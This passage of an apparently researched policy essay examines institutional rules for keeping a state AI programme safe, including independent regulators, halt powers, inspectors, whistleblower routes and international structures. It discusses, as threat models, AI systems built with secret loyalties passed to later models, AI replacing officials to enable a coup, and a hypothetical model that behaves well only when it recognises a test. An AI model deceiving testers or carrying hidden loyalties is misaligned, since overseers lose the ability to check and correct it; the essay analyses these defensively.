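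These cases are good evidence that a warning about catastrophic AI doesn't by itself make a government start a military AI programme or take over its laboratories. They don't show whether institutions, rivalry or capacity made the difference. China is the only one of the three racing the United States at the frontier, but it is also the only one-party state, so comparing it with Britain or the EU can't separate the effects of the two. Britain and the EU may have held back partly because they have few frontier developers of their own to take over. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it.

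China, Britain and the EU influenced one another and responded to the United States, so they are not independent cases. Kyle announced the institute's new name three days after Vance dismissed safety worries in Paris, and Chinese officials wrote their rules partly in response to ChatGPT. The EU is also hard to compare with the other two because it has no army. Secrecy makes the comparison less reliable still, since Britain publishes its safety tests while China reveals little about its military AI, and a secret military programme in any of the three could change the conclusion.

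## What rules could keep a government AI programme focused on safety?

A government AI programme could give a few officials unchecked power or keep them under close supervision. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, concludes in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that this difference matters more than whether there is one project or several. Several rules could help, but officials could get round each of them, so much depends on how hard that would be.

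### Separating the builders from the regulator

An agency that wants a model to succeed is badly placed to judge whether it is safe, which is partly why Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The usual remedy is to give a body that neither builds nor buys the technology the power to stop the work. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has the opposite design. According to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), its leaders include the director of national intelligence, the Pentagon's head of research and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

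Clayton defends this by pointing to aviation, where he says the government "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time" (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). But in 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed the aviation regulator's duty to promote the industry.

A president could defeat the separation by dismissing the regulator. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Trump had lawfully fired an FTC commissioner without cause. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that Congress can now protect officials from dismissal only if their agency "exercises no part of the executive power". Ordering a laboratory to stop training would almost certainly count as executive power. The Federal Reserve may be an exception, since the Court let a Fed governor stay in office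 while her case continues, according to TPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

Congress could instead put inspectors in its own branch of government. A president can't dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give that official the job of carrying out laws. So the president could probably fire the head of any American agency with the power to halt a model, while inspectors he couldn't fire could only report what they found.

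### A civilian agency that can stop the work

In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna called for an AI agency like those for nuclear energy and aircraft, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The agency would need its own engineers and computing power, or it would see only what AI laboratories chose to show it. The aviation regulator had let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification before two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Developers' fees could pay for an AI agency, just as licence fees cover most of the nuclear regulator's costs. This would spare it some budget fights but give it a reason to want the industry to grow.

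The power to halt AI work can cover training, use inside the laboratory, or release. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to be able to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That power could fail to address the main danger in a state programme, because a military laboratory may never release its model. The FRONTIER Act, a redrafted House bill, comes closer to addressing it because it would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

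If training may continue until the regulator objects, a president could prevent objections by leaving the regulator's job vacant. Requiring written permission would close this loophole, because training couldn't proceed during a vacancy, though the president could still appoint an acting head who would sign.

In September, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would make stopping the default. Heffernan, who opposes the bill, writes in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* that it would pause all systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued safety rules. The pause would also forbid fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model), so it might prevent a laboratory from repairing a dangerous model. Congress has not voted on the bill, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights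 on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on which safety proposals could pass.

Someone must also decide how much danger justifies a halt. Khlaaf and Myers West report Starr's view that armed forces and autocracies judge risk mainly by what preserves the regime, while democracies also count the risk to each individual. If he was right, a defence command shouldn't set its own limit on risk. Congress could set the limit in advance, for example by requiring a halt whenever a model hides its abilities from testers.

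### Inspectors and staff who object

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes stationing inspectors inside AI companies, interviewing staff regularly, and running a hotline whose operators can recognise an AI emergency. Inspectors in a secret state laboratory would need security clearances, and they should have a legal duty to report to Congress, whereas the auditors under the White House accord report to company boards. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends informing legislators from every major party, which would make it harder for a president's allies to suppress a finding.

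The executive branch could remove an inspector by revoking their security clearance. To discourage this, the law could require work to stop until a replacement arrived. Congress would also have to avoid a loophole in the rules on covert operations that lets a president share the most sensitive information with only eight congressional leaders.

Inspectors will miss things that staff notice. Wasil and colleagues imagine employees who fear that their company's new system threatens national security but don't know whom to tell. American intelligence staff already have a legal route to Congress through an inspector general, but it nearly failed in 2019. The acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and Congress learned of it only because the inspector general told the intelligence committees it existed. Trump later fired the inspector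 general. A right for staff to go straight to a committee would be harder to block, and it should cover contractors, since they might do much of the work.

### How a small group could seize power

Forethought describes three ways AI far more capable than today's could help a small group seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. The head of a laboratory could order its models to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on until the armed forces were using a compromised system. Or a few people could keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack the army's robots.

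A single state project would make each of these easier. No competitor would understand its models well enough to check them for hidden loyalties, and the project wouldn't have to sell its best systems to anyone. The armed forces would also depend on one supplier, so a single hidden fault could affect all their AI systems.

Forethought suggests banning the use of fully autonomous weapons against the country's own citizens. No single person should command enough of these weapons to stage a coup, so orders to large groups of weapons could require several officials' approval. Each weapon could also have an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. If the armed forces bought from several developers, a secret loyalty in one developer's models would affect only part of the force.

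Such a ban would need careful wording. American law generally keeps the army out of police work, but the Insurrection Act lets the president use troops against serious unrest. If designers train a system to obey both the law and the president without saying which comes first, it may follow an illegal order. A ban on weapons would not cover surveillance, so Congress could also require a warrant before officials use AI to combine an American's location, purchases and messages into one profile.

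### One project or several?

Forethought tentatively opposes merging Western AI development into one project, mainly because of the danger of a coup. Merging would reduce racing between Western companies, and one project is probably easier to guard than several. But China might respond by speeding up its own development and trying harder to steal the model weights, so the effects on the international race and on security are unclear. If the companies stay separate, they may also compete to look responsible.

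Forethought calls the overall question very uncertain, and its answer depends on debatable assumptions. It assumes the government can regulate racing between companies and help several laboratories protect their weights. Congress had passed no broad AI law by October 2026, so the first assumption looks optimistic. Forethought also puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%. People who think that danger is much greater might accept more risk of a coup in return for a project that could slow down, if they believed it would.

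Some designs fall between the two. A central project could do only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests, then share its models with companies that would adapt and sell them. Or several companies could develop models but need a central body's approval for a large increase in capability. Forethought also suggests requiring the leading developer to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. This would keep competitors close behind but also give spies more places to steal from.

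### Public shares and foreign partners

A government can take a share of AI profits without running the companies. Kalash would keep his proposed public fund outside any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI. Independent trustees with a purely financial role would fill any seats the fund held on company boards. These rules are meant to limit the "built-in conflict of interest" that Senator Angus King sees in public stakes (quoted in Chalfant, 2026, *Debatable*).

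Sanders prefers voting shares and equal representation on each company's board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI*. Unlike a fund without votes, voting shares could let a cautious government slow a company down, but they could also let the next government speed up its military work.

Foreign partners could make it harder for one government to misuse an AI project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a body modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds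 of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block such a decision.

The proposal's list of major decisions doesn't include starting or stopping a training run. Giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres would partly fill that gap, though according to the proposal the US might refuse them. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, so no country could assemble them alone. But a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half the computing power would be in the United States, so an American president might be able to seize a working copy. China could join only as a lesser member, so it might see the project as a rival alliance.

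### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose a state laboratory finds that its best model behaves well when it recognises a test but differently otherwise, and intelligence officers report that a rival is three months behind. Wasil and colleagues describe a private company in a similar position that keeps using its model because it fears a less careful competitor.

Under a defence command, the testers report to the laboratory's director, who reports to the general in charge. The general is responsible for both safety and keeping the lead over the rival. Suppose the general's staff estimate a 5% chance of disaster if work continues and a 1% chance if it pauses for a three-month investigation, but expect the delay to raise the chance of the rival getting ahead by 20 percentage points. The delay removes four percentage points of disaster risk, so it is worthwhile only if losing the lead is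 less than a fifth as bad as a disaster.

A general whose job is to stay ahead may well decide that losing the lead is worse than that. He asks for extra monitoring and continues, perhaps after consulting the defence secretary and the president. Clayton reasoned similarly when he rejected a pause because other countries would keep developing AI, as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports. The general's decision may be right, but nobody outside the command checks the 20% estimate. If the true figure were four percentage points, the delay would be worthwhile as long as a disaster was worse than losing the lead.

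With a separate civilian regulator, the inspector at the laboratory receives the test result the same day. The test found deception, which breaches one of the limits set by Congress, so permission to train and use the model lapses automatically. The regulator tells the congressional committees and asks outside evaluators to repeat the tests. The defence department can ask for an exemption, but it has to provide a written estimate of the rival's progress for review by people who don't work for the general. The president can overrule the regulator only by signing an order that Congress sees and that expires after 30 days.

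The regulator could make the opposite mistake and stop the work over a false alarm while a real rival catches up. It also needs a rule for restarting. If the laboratory retrains the model until it passes the same test, the model may only learn to recognise tests better. Evaluators would need tests that the laboratory hadn't seen, and preferably some understanding of why the model deceived them. The regulator could also warn the rival government about the fault. In the two-country game, that would help if it made the rival more afraid of the technology and so more likely to hold back.

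Neither arrangement will work well if people first try it during a crisis. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills, which would show, for example, whether the inspector can reach the regulator at night and whether laboratory staff know how to shut the model down.

### Emergency powers

A president can override all these rules by declaring an emergency, which is the strongest reason to doubt them. After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush ordered the National Security Agency to monitor some Americans' international communications without the warrants required by law. Congress later legalised much of the programme. Even people who want AI development stopped may increase a president's power. AP reports that Sanders wants the country to treat AI development as a national emergency, but a formal declaration would give new powers to the president, not to a safety regulator.

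Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that he couldn't remove all of them alone and that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. Rules also give officials a reason to refuse to cooperate. In 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify that Bush's surveillance programme was lawful. Bush renewed it without him, but changed it after Comey and the director of the FBI prepared to resign. This protection would weaken if AI systems replaced the officials who might refuse.

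Courts sometimes stop a president even in wartime. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and he returned the mills. Several justices stressed that Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents this power in 1947. A law on AI would therefore be harder to override if it expressly barred the president from using general emergency powers to restart a halted model, and listed the only circumstances in which he could restart one.
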